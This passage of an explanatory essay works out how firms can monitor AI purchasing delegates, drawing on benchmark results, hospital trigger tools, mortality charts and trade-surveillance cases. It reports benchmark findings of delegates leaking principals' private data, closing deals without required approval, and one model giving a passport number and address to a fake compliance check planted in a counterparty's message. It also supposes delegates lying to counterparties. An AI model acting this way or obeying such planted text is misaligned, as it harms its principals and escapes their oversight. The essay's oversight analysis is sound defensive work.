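It should probably also do so for each type of task. In the calendar task, GPT-4.1 was robust 63% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 90%. The model that was negligent in nearly every purchase was diligent and successful in most of its scheduling.

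The remedies differ too. A firm with the GPT-4.1 buyer would learn what it needed from the first few records, and could then rewrite the instructions or change the model. With the other three, reviewers would mostly report that the process was sound, but the firm would still be paying too much. Microsoft describes such results as a gap in capability. The firm would need a better negotiator, because reading more records wouldn't close that gap.

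### Newer models, and a different seller

Later results on a version of the same marketplace look completely different. Hua and colleagues, writing in August 2026, report these average surplus shares for four models playing the buyer:

| Model | Surplus share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 |

GPT-5.5 captured almost all the available value in the version of the task that Hua and colleagues adapted for training. GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 on that version, after scoring at or near zero in Microsoft's own test. The model is the same, so the difference must come mainly from the scenarios, the instructions or the opponent, and GPT-5.5's result therefore doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. Hua and colleagues measured only results, and nobody appears to have published process scores for newer models on this test, so there is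 no way to tell which of GPT-5.5's few bad deals were negligent and which were ineffective.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a rival test, criticizes Microsoft's design because when a language model plays the counterparty, results depend on which model it is, and disclosing a secret has no measured economic cost. It instead uses a scripted counterparty in 1,764 paired scenarios, with fixed rules for how its terms change when the agent discloses something. Microsoft's comparison between buyers is fair because they all faced the same opponent, but it cannot show how those buyers would do against a different one. The jump in GPT-4.1's score suggests that their results can change drastically.

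A firm cannot dictate how its sellers negotiate. If a delegate's results suddenly get worse, there is a serious possibility that the other side's software has changed, which a reviewer may not discover by reading the delegate's own messages.

### What hospital reviewers found

The English health service has tried something close to a triggered review of whole hospitals. In 2013 the Keogh review investigated 14 hospital trusts, organisations that run one or more hospitals, because their death rates had been higher than expected for two years in a row. The measure was the standardised mortality ratio, which is 100 when deaths match the expected number. One of the review's main recommendations was to find out whether these ratios were related to avoidable deaths.

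In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) drew 100 deaths at random from each of 34 hospital trusts, chosen to cover the whole range of mortality ratios. They had 67 experienced doctors read the case records, each working only at trusts with which they had no previous connection. The doctors judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6%, more likely than not to have been avoidable.

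A trust with a ratio ten points higher had only 0.3 percentage points more avoidable deaths (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). Someone who read 1,000 records from each trust might expect to find about 39 avoidable deaths at a trust with a ratio of 115 and 36 at a trust with a ratio of 105, and that difference could be due to chance.

The study does not quite rule out a useful link, because its interval extends beyond 0.5, the smallest coefficient that Hogan and colleagues had decided would matter clinically. They think a larger study would be unlikely to find one that big, because avoidable deaths are a small share of all deaths and vary little as a share between trusts. They also accept that both measures are flawed. The ratios leave out how severe each patient's main illness was, and the reviewing doctors agreed only moderately in their verdicts. But the doctors could have looked up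 a trust's ratio, and knowing it might have made the link look stronger than it was.

For a single deal, the 3.6% is the more relevant figure. Death is about as bad as a medical outcome gets, yet reviewers who opened the record because of a death judged the death avoidable in only one case in 28. Counting deaths with even slight evidence of avoidability raises this to 10%.

But a death counted as avoidable only if better care would have prevented it. If a doctor gave the wrong drug to a patient who would have died anyway, the care was faulty but the death did not count. The share of deaths with some fault in care must therefore have been higher than the share judged avoidable. The researchers also reviewed no survivors, so the study cannot show whether faulty care was more common among patients who died than among those who survived.

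### Why the ratio predicts so little

Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012) had already estimated how well such ratios could work at best, in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*. If 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, at most 9% of the hospitals with the top 2.5% of ratios would also be among the 2.5% with the most preventable deaths. If 15% are preventable, that share could rise to 30%.

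The lower figure looks more accurate. Hogan and colleagues found 3.6%, and *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* classes 8.4% of deaths as "possibly preventable" but cautions that only some of them actually were.

The model works by estimating how much of the variation between hospitals' ratios comes from preventable deaths. A simplified reconstruction, which is not the paper's own equation, shows why the answer is so sensitive to the preventable share:

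explained share = (p × c)² / ((p × c)² + σ²)

Here p is the share of deaths that are preventable, c is how widely hospitals' preventable death rates vary relative to their average, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratios from all other causes, counting a ratio of 100 as 1. The explained share is the square of the correlation between the ratio and preventable mortality. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, an explained share of 8% produces the 9% overlap that Girling and colleagues give as their lower ceiling. Raising p from 6% to 15%, with c and σ unchanged, multiplies (p × c)² by 6.25. This raises the explained share to 36% and the overlap to about 25%. Girling and colleagues give a somewhat higher overlap of 30%, so their full model differs in its details, but both show a steep rise.

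Most of these quantities have a counterpart when a firm compares several delegates by their average scores:

- p × c corresponds to how much the delegates differ in the money they lose through faults.
- σ corresponds to differences that the baseline missed, such as harder sellers, unrecorded shortages or poorer briefs.
- The 2.5% cut-off corresponds to the threshold.

The preventable share, p, is harder to translate because a patient either dies or survives, whereas overpayments vary in size, and a fault may account for $3 of a $16 overpayment. Unlike a hospital, a firm can rerun the delegate on the same simulated purchase, with and without the fault, and measure the fault's effect directly.

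The 9% ceiling does not apply to single deals. In the example with 1,000 purchases, faults explain about 10% of the variation in outcome scores, nearly as little as in the hospital calculation, yet the predictive value is 42%. This is partly because a flagged deal counts as a success if the reviewer finds any fault, while a flagged hospital has to be among the worst 2.5%. The example also puts all the damage in one deal in 20, which makes it easier to see. If the delegate made small mistakes in nearly every deal, scores would be a much poorer guide to which records to open.

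### A weak signal or a random draw

A supporter of triggers can reply that 9% is up to 3.6 times as good as random selection, since a hospital picked at random has a 2.5% chance of being among the worst 2.5%. The advantage is larger in the purchasing example, where reviewers with time for 37 records would find about 15 faulty deals using the trigger and about 2 by drawing at random. Even with a base rate of 1%, where seven of every eight flagged deals are sound, a flagged deal is 12 times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random.

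Richard Lilford, one of Girling's co-authors, rejects this reasoning for hospitals. He told Medical Xpress (2012) that overall mortality should not be used "even as a survey tool" unless more than 25% of deaths are preventable, and that it is better to look directly at the quality of care.

His position makes more sense for hospitals than for delegates. If 91% of the flagged hospitals are not among the worst, flagging them may do a lot of damage by frightening patients and staff. An unnecessary review of a delegate wastes only the reviewer's time, because the delegate has no reputation to lose. A false alarm does more harm if the principal acts on the score alone, for instance by suspending the delegate or withholding the supplier's fee before anyone has read the record. At a predictive value of 42%, that would be a mistake more often than not.

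Another objection from the hospital debate, which applies to both, is that a trigger may be biased, while a lottery is not. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* argues that risk adjustment can increase the bias it is supposed to reduce. The same could happen in a purchasing department. Suppose the baseline allows an extra $10 a chair for urgent orders, and one office marks every order as urgent. The delegate could overpay by $10 a chair on all of that office's orders without producing an abnormal score. Reviewers would spend their time on offices that filled in the form honestly, so the trigger would do worse than the lottery for the office that didn't.

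Finding more faults per record also doesn't always make the best use of reviewers. Because a delegate repeats itself, the 15 faulty deals may all contain the same fault, in which case the last 14 add little. Two faulty deals found at random could be more useful if they reveal different problems. The trigger helps most when faults are varied and expensive, because it tends to select those that cost the principal most.

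Lilford's advice to examine quality directly is also easier to follow with delegates than with doctors, because a delegate leaves a complete written record. Software can check the whole record for simple faults, so the trigger is most useful for finding faults that take a reviewer's judgment to recognise.

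## Setting the threshold between missed failures and false alarms

With a threshold of −2, 42% of the flagged deals in the earlier example contained a fault, but reviewers never saw 35 of the month's 50 faulty purchases. A threshold closer to zero would catch more of them but also send reviewers many more soundly decided deals. The right threshold depends on what a review costs and what catching a failure is worth.

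### A threshold from costs and benefits

Suppose a review takes $20 of a reviewer's time, and catching a process failure is worth $200. The $200 comes from later deals in which the delegate would have repeated the fault. If reviewers recognise every fault they meet, a review pays for itself when

probability of a failure, given the score × value of catching it > cost of the review

With these figures the probability has to exceed 20/200, or 10%.

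Bayes' rule converts that into a score. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The odds before scoring were 0.053, so the score has to raise them by a factor of 2.11. The likelihood ratio at a score of s was e^(−1.5s − 1.125), which equals 2.11 when s is about −1.25. The firm should review deals that score −1.25 or lower.

The same steps give a formula for other figures, provided that the scores of sound and faulty deals follow bell curves of equal width:

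threshold = −d/2 − (1/d) × ln[(C / (V − C)) × ((1 − b) / b)]

Here d is the gap between the average sound deal and the average faulty one, b is the base rate, C is the cost of a review and V is the value of catching a failure. If V is no larger than C, no deal is worth reviewing.

The table compares four thresholds over the month's 1,000 purchases. The net benefit is $200 for each failure caught minus $20 for each review, calculated from unrounded counts.

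| Threshold | Reviews | Failures caught | Failures missed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 185 | 35 | 15 | $3,210 |
| −1.25 | 131 | 30 | 20 | $3,380 |
| −1.5 | 88 | 25 | 25 | $3,230 |
| −2 | 37 | 15 | 35 | $2,340 |

The best threshold still misses 20 of 50 failures, and 77% of the records it sends to reviewers have nothing wrong. Neither figure means the firm has made a mistake. Moving the threshold from −1.25 to −1 would add about $1,090 in review costs and catch additional failures worth about $920.

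A firm could easily set the wrong threshold if it looked only at the average predictive value across all flagged deals, rather than the predictive value near the threshold. At a threshold of −1, 19% of flagged deals are faulty, so a $20 review returns about $37 on average and the programme looks profitable. But a deal scoring exactly −1 has only a 7% chance of being faulty, so reviewing it returns about $14, less than the review costs.

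The net benefit changes little between −1.5 and −1, so a firm need not set the threshold to two decimal places. Roughly correct estimates of the costs and the base rate matter more.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold can vary widely with deal size, so a firm that buys both chairs and van repairs should use a separate threshold for each. In the 200-chair purchase, prices had a standard deviation of $8, so a fault that raises the price by 1.5 standard deviations costs $12 a chair, or $2,400 on the order. If a review prevents one repeat, the threshold rises to about +0.5, and the firm should review roughly 70% of such orders, including many that came out slightly better than expected. For the van repairs, with a standard deviation of $40, preventing one repeat saves only $60, so the threshold falls to −2.25 and 1,000 repairs would produce about 23 reviews.

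The best threshold also depends on the base rate of faults. If the firm corrects most of the delegate's faults and only 1% of purchases are still faulty, the best threshold falls to −2.35, with about 11 reviews a month. Leaving it at −1.25 would produce 111 reviews and lose about $1,020 a month. Reviewers who complain that they no longer find anything may be right, and if so, the firm should send them fewer deals.

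Using the $200 figure also assumes that every failure caught is worth the same. Suppose instead that all 50 faulty purchases contain the same fault, and finding it once is enough to fix it. A threshold of −3 would flag about five deals a month, with a 97% chance that at least one contained the fault. Almost all of the 126 extra reviews at −1.25 would then be wasted. If the 50 faults are all different, −1.25 is still the right threshold. A new firm won't know which case it is in, but it could review the deals with the worst scores first and stop reading similar deals once reviewers have identified a common fault.

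Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of the faults they meet, sending a faulty deal to review is worth $140 on average, and the threshold falls to about −1.5. They may also find fault with sound decisions, which may lead the firm to rewrite instructions that were working. Suppose this happens in 10% of sound deals and costs $100 each time. The probability of a real fault must now exceed 20% to justify a review, and the threshold falls to about −1.8. Better reviewers would be preferable, but until the firm has them, it should review fewer deals and choose those more likely to contain a real fault.

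Finally, the firm may have a fixed number of reviewers. If they can read 60 records a month, they should review the 60 deals with the largest expected benefit, here those scoring about −1.73 or worse, and would catch about 20 failures. The next deal in the queue has a 19% chance of being faulty, so reviewing it would have an expected benefit of about $37 and cost $20. The firm therefore has a reason to hire more reviewers until it can review every deal with at least a 10% chance of being faulty.

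All these cases assume that a worse score always makes a fault more likely. That isn't true of paying list prices without haggling, for which scores averaged −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If this were the only fault and affected 5% of deals, the cost rule would select deals scoring between about −0.94 and −0.39 but not the terrible ones. The benefit would be only about $260 a month, so a software check for missing counter-offers would probably be a better way to find this fault.

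### Simpler rules

Many firms won't know the value of a catch or the base rate, and may prefer a rule that needs neither, such as a limit on the false-alarm rate. Statisticians usually use this term for the share of sound deals that get flagged. A limit of 5% puts the threshold at −1.645. To set it, the firm needs to know only how the scores of sound deals vary, which it can estimate from simulated purchases before it has seen any faults. People also use "false-alarm rate" for the share of flagged deals that turn out to be sound, so a firm should ask a vendor which figure it is quoting. In the example, 11% of sound deals are flagged, and 77% of flagged deals are sound.

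The weakness is that the threshold doesn't depend on how common or expensive faults are. If one purchase in 1,000 were faulty, the firm would spend about $1,000 a month on reviews and catch one fault every two or three months.

Another option is to review a fixed quota of deals, such as the worst 50 each month. This suits a small team because the workload never changes, but it also means the team won't review more deals when something goes badly wrong. The table shows how each rule performs if a change to the underlying model raises the share of faulty purchases from 5% to 20%.

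| Rule | Reviews at 5% | Caught, of 50 | Reviews at 20% | Caught, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits, with the base rate updated | 131 | 30 | 514 | 180 |
| Flag 5% of sound deals | 70 | 22 | 128 | 88 |
| Review the worst 50 | 50 | 18 | 50 | 42 |

The first row overstates how well the cost-based rule would do, because a firm wouldn't know immediately that the base rate had risen. If it kept the threshold at −1.25, it would still review 205 deals and catch 120 failures, and the jump in flagged deals would be a warning. A quota fixes the number of flagged deals, so a firm using one would not see that jump and should at least track the score of the fiftieth-worst deal.

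A firm can also require a review after certain events, whatever the score, such as a price beyond the principal's limit, a contract closed without a required approval, or a message from the counterparty that contains hidden instructions. These events are often strong evidence of a fault. Other events deserve a review because the possible harm is large. If a missed failure could cost $50,000, a $20 review is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above one in 2,500.

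Mandatory reviews work well alongside a score, but the list of events that trigger them needs pruning. People readily add an event after an embarrassing deal and are reluctant to remove one. The firm can apply the same test as before: if catching a fault is worth $200, it should remove any event that leads reviewers to a fault less than 10% of the time.

### How well hospital trigger tools work

Hospitals have used lists of this kind, called trigger tools, for decades. Each tool lists clues in a patient's record that the patient may have suffered an adverse event, meaning harm caused by care rather than by the illness. An unplanned return to the operating theatre is one such clue. A nurse usually looks for the clues, and a doctor then reads the flagged records to decide whether there was harm. The two best-known tools are the Harvard Medical Practice Study criteria, published in 1991, and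 the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement introduced in 2003 because the Harvard method took too much staff time.

Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries. They report these averages:

| Measure | Global Trigger Tool | Harvard criteria |
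|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| Specificity | 68.2% | 11.5% |
| Predictive value | 54.5% | 43.9% |

These averages are less reliable than they look. Two-thirds of the studies gave no predictive values, and the Global Trigger Tool figures come from about ten studies, weighted equally regardless of size. An earlier review of eight studies put that tool's predictive value at 30.4%.

The Harvard specificity of 11.5% comes from a single Spanish study and is probably misleading. Taken literally, it means that patients without an adverse event were more likely to have a trigger (88.5%) than patients with one (73.9%), so a trigger would be a reason not to open the record. It also doesn't fit the study's other figures. If 11.9% of patients had an adverse event, as the study states, the predictive value should have been about 10%, but the study reported 37.9%. These figures are consistent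 only if about 42% of patients had an adverse event, so the study presumably calculated them on a selected group of records.

In a better test, reviewers also read the untriggered records. Pérez Zapata, Rodríguez Cuéllar and colleagues (2022) did this for 1,132 surgical patients in 31 Spanish hospitals in *Predictive Power of the "Trigger Tool" for the detection of adverse events*. The tool flagged a record if any of its 40 triggers was present. Its sensitivity was 86% and its specificity 80%, and 67% of flagged patients had suffered an adverse event. At the same specificity, the trigger in the purchasing example would catch 75% of failures, so the surgical tool separates cases with and without a bad outcome somewhat better than the example's invented bell curves do.

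The predictive value was high largely because adverse events were common, affecting 31.5% of the patients. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 237 of the firm's 1,000 purchases, and only 18% of those would contain a fault.

An adverse event is only a bad result, though. A preventable one is closer to a process failure, and the doctors judged 34% of the events preventable. For preventable events, the tool's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity was 67%. The study's figures imply that between a quarter and a third of flagged patients had suffered a preventable event, less than half the headline 67%.

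Pérez Zapata and colleagues then used a statistical model to cut the 40 triggers to 12. Sensitivity fell to 83.5% and specificity rose to 83.3%. Among these patients, the shorter list, which they call an optimised tool, would have meant about 39 fewer full reviews and about 10 more missed adverse events. It is better only if catching an event is worth less than about four reviews. In the purchasing example, a catch is worth ten reviews, so the firm would keep the longer list unless looking for the extra 28 triggers was expensive. The researchers also chose the 12 triggers using the same patients on whom they measured the results, which usually makes a model look better than it will be on new patients. They say that future studies must validate the list, though they also recommend using it immediately.

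Some earlier hospital studies kept triggers with a predictive value above 5%, and another kept those above 10%. Under the cost rule, a 5% cut-off makes sense if catching an adverse event is worth 20 reviews, and a 10% cut-off if it is worth ten.

Hospitals can't safely copy these predictive values from each other. Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, reviewed 11 studies that used software for at least part of the search. Individual triggers had predictive values from 0% to 100%, with a median of 40%. One trigger, naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), pointed to an adverse event in 20% of cases in one study and 91% in another. A purchasing firm should expect similar differences between departments, and even more so between companies.

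Human screening adds another source of error. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, asked a team of experienced nurses at a Dutch hospital to rescreen 100 records without knowing the first result. The first screening had found triggers in half of the records. The two screenings agreed on 75 records, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The nurses found triggers in 20 records where the first screening had found none. Five of those 20 patients had suffered adverse events, and no doctor would have read their records under the hospital's normal procedure.

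Software would compute outcome scores consistently, but that would not necessarily reduce false alarms. The Dutch tool's specificity was only 58%, and Klein and colleagues concluded that the many false alarms made the process costly.

### From a trading alert to a regulator's report

Trade surveillance is closer to a purchasing delegate's situation in one respect, because software first screens a huge number of transactions. In the UK, investment firms must watch for market abuse, which includes insider trading and price manipulation. A firm usually starts by assessing which kinds of abuse could occur in each part of its business. It then sets up alert scenarios, such as a client buying shares shortly before an announcement that raises their price, and chooses how large or how recent a trade must be to trigger an alert.

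An analyst reads each alert and either closes it or escalates it. Once the firm has a reasonable suspicion of market abuse, it must send a suspicious transaction and order report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, without delay, even if it has not finished its own investigation. The FCA's 2024 data include 3,944 such reports about shares, over 90% of them concerning insider dealing, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*.

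The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022), a newsletter based mainly on the regulator's contact with small and medium-sized firms, criticises those that use one threshold for very different instruments. A price move that would be unusual in a government bond may be ordinary in a small company's shares. A firm that uses the same threshold for both will either miss abuse in the less volatile instrument or get too many alerts from the more volatile one.

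Outcome scores partly solve this problem by using a separate spread for each class, but equal scores are still not enough reason to treat two cases the same way, as the van repairs and the chair orders showed.

The FCA's *Market Watch 56* (2018) criticised firms for relying on their software's default settings and for checking their thresholds against the average number of alerts at similar firms, because every firm has its own business and clients. In the purchasing example, the firm should review 11 deals a month if the base rate is 1% and 514 if it is 20%. If two companies with these base rates each adopted their average, the first would waste most of its reviewers' time and the second would miss a large share of its failures.

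Some bad settings are too narrow. The FCA found that a few firms searching for insider dealing checked only the 24 hours before an announcement, although people may know the information long before that. In the United States, FX News Group's *FINRA fines SpeedRoute for alleged rule violations* describes a broker whose system looked for layering, which means placing several orders to give a false impression of supply or demand. The system produced an alert only if there were seven or more suspicious open orders, but a trader can layer with fewer. Anyone who learns a fixed count like this also knows how many suspicious orders they can place without triggering an alert.

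No trustworthy false-alarm rate for firms' trade surveillance seems to have been published. The closest official figures are for a regulator's own system. *REP 450 Market integrity report* (2015), from the Australian securities regulator ASIC, lists 18,388 trading alerts, 102 inquiries and 37 referrals for further investigation in the first half of 2015, or one inquiry for every 180 alerts and one referral for every 497. The proportions were similar in the second half of 2013, with 19,255 alerts, 102 inquiries and 31 referrals.

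We can't conclude that 99.4% of the alerts were false, because many may concern the same trader and the regulator may have dropped some that pointed to real misconduct. A referral doesn't prove misconduct either. The FCA's *Information on insider dealing* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, says that in British data one case may correspond to dozens of alerts and reports. The FCA also says it does not aim for a fixed conversion rate from alerts to cases and accepts different levels of false positives for different alerts.

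That is a sensible position for a regulator, and it fits the cost rule, under which the acceptable share of false alarms rises with the value of catching a failure. But it gives a firm no rate to copy, so the firm will have to measure its own by recording what reviewers conclude about each flagged deal.

### When reviewers get too many alerts

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers are equally careful with 37 records or 185, but they may skim when they have more to read. Suppose the firm's reviewers can read 60 records carefully and find 90% of the failures in them, but find only half if they have to read 185 in the same time. They would find about 18 failures in the 60 records and about 17 in the 185, so reviewing three times as many records would not catch more failures.

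Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* describes a far worse American case, which FINRA settled with the broker Velocity Clearing on 30 September 2025. Velocity's surveillance system produced nearly 150,000 alerts about possible manipulation, and staff closed 98% of them without investigating. They closed about a third on the day the alerts appeared, sometimes hundreds or thousands in one day.

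Velocity replaced the system in July 2023, and the new one produced about 15.2 million alerts, according to FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance*. By early 2025, more than 5.2 million were still unreviewed. Even if the total covers the whole period up to the settlement, the system averaged more than 25,000 alerts per trading day. At one minute per alert, reviewing them all would take over 50 people working full time. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* notes that the firm had at times relied on a single employee.

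Besides being understaffed, the reviewers had no written guidance on what to consider in an alert, how to judge a customer's explanation or when to tell a supervisor. The FCA saw a milder form of this in Britain, where some firms told analysts to look for signs of market abuse without explaining what the signs were. Analysts then closed alerts that they should have escalated. Hiring more reviewers would have been only a partial fix at firms like these.

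Closing alerts in bulk also ruins the data a firm needs for setting its threshold. If staff close 98% of alerts unread and the firm counts them as false alarms, the measured predictive value cannot exceed 2%, whatever the alerts contained. If a review costs $20 and catching a failure brings a $200 benefit, the firm would conclude the trigger was worthless and perhaps switch it off. The firm should therefore record a deal that nobody read as "not reviewed" and leave it out of the calculation.

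A broker with a smaller overload cut its alerts and added analysts. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities* describes a system that produced about 100 alerts each trading day from 2016 to 2019 for two or three analysts, who also had other duties. Even with no other work, they would have had less than 15 minutes per alert. In September 2019 the firm moved to a system with fewer false positives, which produced about 50 alerts a day, and in 2020 it added three analysts. That left each analyst with roughly ten alerts a day. These figures don't show whether the new system also missed more abuse, since either better targeting or a less sensitive trigger could have lowered the alert count.

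The easiest response to overload is to lower the threshold until staff can handle the number of alerts. Appiah (2022), in *A Closer Look at “Effective” Surveillance*, warns that firms which do this are much more likely to miss suspicious trades. He works for a company that sells surveillance software, but the purchasing example supports his warning. Cutting the reviews from 131 to 60 leaves about ten more failures undetected each month.

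Even so, 60 careful reviews are better than 131 careless ones. A purchasing firm also has more freedom than a broker to limit its reviews. The law requires a broker to detect and report market abuse, even when it is short of staff. A principal checking its own delegate mostly risks its own money, and may reasonably decide that some failures cost too much to find. It should make that decision openly and estimate what the missed failures cost, so that somebody can compare the loss with the price of another reviewer.

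## Failures the trigger misses and how to find them

In the purchasing example, even the most profitable threshold left 20 of the month's 50 faulty deals unread. That number comes from invented bell curves, and a real firm would not know how many failures its trigger misses. The curves also cover only faults that tend to worsen the price. A trigger can miss failures for four reasons, which need different remedies.

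| Why the trigger misses the failure | Example | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The result was lucky | The delegate takes the first offer, from a seller clearing a warehouse | Reading deals drawn by lot |
| The fault did not affect the price | The delegate gives the seller a confidential document | Software checks on messages, and reading deals drawn by lot |
| The loss on each deal is small | The delegate concedes slightly too soon in every negotiation | A running total of outcome scores |
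| The trigger is broken | Deals in euros never reach the scoring system | Test deals, and a comparison with payment records |

### Good prices from faulty deals

About 3 of the 50 faulty deals in the example score above 0, so they look better than the average sound deal. The firm could review every deal that scored below 0, about 520 a month, and still miss them.

These lucky deals are worth finding, because a delegate that takes the first offer from a seller clearing a warehouse will probably take the first offer from an expensive seller too.

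Other faults don't affect the price. SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test behind Liu's results, gives each delegate private facts about its principal, such as a diagnosis or an account balance, and checks whether they appear in messages to the other side. Liu found leaks in 3% to 33% of negotiations, depending on the model. The scripted counterparty's offers did not depend on these facts, so leaking them did not change the price. In one case, the counterparty's message contained a fake compliance check, and Gemma-4-12B replied with its principal's passport number and home address.

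A delegate can also exceed its authority at a normal price. The models accepted a deal or shared a protected document without a required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. In some scenarios the simulated principal tightened its limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old limit. Prevention works better than review for part of this problem. Liu tested a software guard on one model that blocked binding steps without approval, and it removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It did nothing to stop leaks because it did not inspect messages.

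Disclosing the principal's limit usually costs money, so an outcome trigger has some chance of catching it. In Liu's test, a simple rule-based agent captured 0.70 of the achievable surplus. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, its surplus fell to zero. With the limit disclosed, the two language models he tested lost about 0.3 on the deals they still reached. They also reached fewer deals, by 18 and 11 percentage points, and the failed negotiations have no price to score.

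If a counterparty were slower to exploit the disclosure than Liu's, the fault would cost less but be harder to detect. A delegate could disclose its limit for months to sellers that don't react, with no abnormal scores, before meeting one that exploits it.

Lies to the counterparty are even harder to catch, since they may improve the price. Liu's results do not measure them. A second threshold for suspiciously good deals would catch only the most profitable ones. Suppose a lie about a rival quote saves $4 a chair, or half a standard deviation. An upper threshold of +2 standard deviations would flag 6.7% of deals involving that lie, compared with 2.3% of deals without it, and would miss the other 93%.

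### Small losses that add up

Suppose a delegate pays $2.50 too much on every order, about as much as the weaker model in Project Deal cost its users, and prices have a standard deviation of $8. The average score falls by 0.31. With a threshold of −2, the trigger flags 4.6% of deals instead of 2.3%. Reviewers may find nothing wrong in the extra records, because it is hard to tell from one conversation that the delegate conceded $2.50 too much. At 1,000 purchases a month, the loss is $2,500 a month.

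The loss is much easier to see in the average. For 100 deals, the standard error of the average price is $8/√100, or $0.80, so a shortfall of $2.50 is about three standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large in fewer than one batch in 1,000.

Averages have a weakness, though. If the delegate's performance drops halfway through a batch, the good deals before the drop hide part of it. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by keeping a running total that starts again whenever results are good:

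S = max(0, previous S − score − k)

Bad scores are negative, so subtracting them raises S. The constant k is an allowance that stops ordinary bad luck from accumulating, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. With k at 0.5, a deal scoring −1.2 raises S from 0 to 0.7, and a second deal at −0.9 raises it to 1.1. If the next deal scores +0.8, the sum is −0.2, so the formula resets S to 0.

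The usual choice for k is half the drop the firm wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, compares a cumulative-sum chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) with a chart that checks single values against limits of three standard deviations. Both charts detect shifts in either direction. The figures are the average number of observations before an alarm.

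| Shift in the average | Single values | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Single values reveal a large shift slightly sooner, so a firm should keep its ordinary trigger and run the chart beside it.

The $2.50 loss is smaller than any shift in the table. A standard approximation suggests that a chart with these settings that tracks only losses would take about 97 deals to detect it. Lowering k to 0.16 and raising h to 11.4 would cut that to about 60 deals, while still giving a false alarm only about once in 940 deals. At 1,000 purchases a month, the firm would detect the loss in about two days, after losing about $150.

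An alarm does not identify a particular faulty deal, so reviewers should read a sample of the deals made since S last left zero, roughly when the problem began. They can estimate the average shortfall as k + S/N, where N is the number of deals since then. If S reaches 5.4 after 18 deals and k is 0.5, the average shortfall is about 0.8 standard deviations.

After correcting the fault, the firm can restart the chart at half of h instead of zero, in case the correction did not work. In the textbook's example, this cuts the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

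The chart still depends on its baseline. A baseline built from the delegate's own recent deals will gradually absorb the loss, but if the firm never updates the baseline, general inflation will eventually set off the alarm. Using current prices from other buyers as the baseline would avoid both problems.

### What these charts did for English hospitals

Imperial College London has run cumulative-sum charts of deaths in English hospitals since 2007. Each chart covers one of 122 diagnoses and procedures at one hospital trust, and it rises when more patients die than expected from their age, illnesses and other recorded characteristics. An early alert helped prompt the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care.

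*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. It also follows up 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013 that the national regulator had asked trusts to investigate. The trusts found care they could improve in 69% of these cases and thought failings might have affected patients in 25%. In half, they found problems with how staff had coded diagnoses, so some alerts may have come from bad data.

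The 69% is hard to interpret because nobody investigated hospitals without alerts in the same way. Staff who know that an alert has occurred will look for something wrong, and most hospital departments could probably improve something. Cecil and colleagues suggest auditing randomly chosen case notes in hospitals with and without alerts. A firm could similarly compare deals that triggered an alarm with deals from a period without one.

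Running many charts also creates false alarms, even with a strict limit. Imperial set each chart's limit so that chance would produce an alarm in only 0.1% of years. But with 135 trusts and 122 groups, there are 16,470 charts, which would produce about 16 false alarms a year. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, estimate that chance could explain up to 49 of 255 alerts over about three years. A study of Bavarian hospitals, *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, set its limits for a 5% false-alarm probability, which would produce over 800 false alarms on 16,470 charts. A purchasing firm should therefore choose h based on how many charts it runs, although a stricter limit will also detect some real problems later and miss others.

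The same study by Cecil, Bottle and colleagues examined whether deaths fell after alerts. The risk of death, relative to the expected risk, rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert and fell by 61% during the nine months after it. The letters to hospitals may not explain all of this fall, because they typically arrived three months after the alert, and the risk fell by 38% even when the researchers allowed no delay. Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves. The charts also raise alarms when deaths are unusually high, and unusually high numbers tend to fall again by chance (regression to the mean).

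A firm that rewrites its delegate's instructions after an alarm will probably see better scores the following month, even if the new instructions are useless. Running the old and new instructions on the same simulated purchases would be a fairer test.

### Alerts that silently failed

A trigger can also miss failures because somebody set it up wrongly. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three firms whose trade surveillance had faults that went unnoticed for years.

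Firm A bought a system that looked for insider dealing by matching large price moves with news. Nobody had activated the news feed, so the system produced no insider dealing alerts for over three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about a suspicious trade the firm had not reported.

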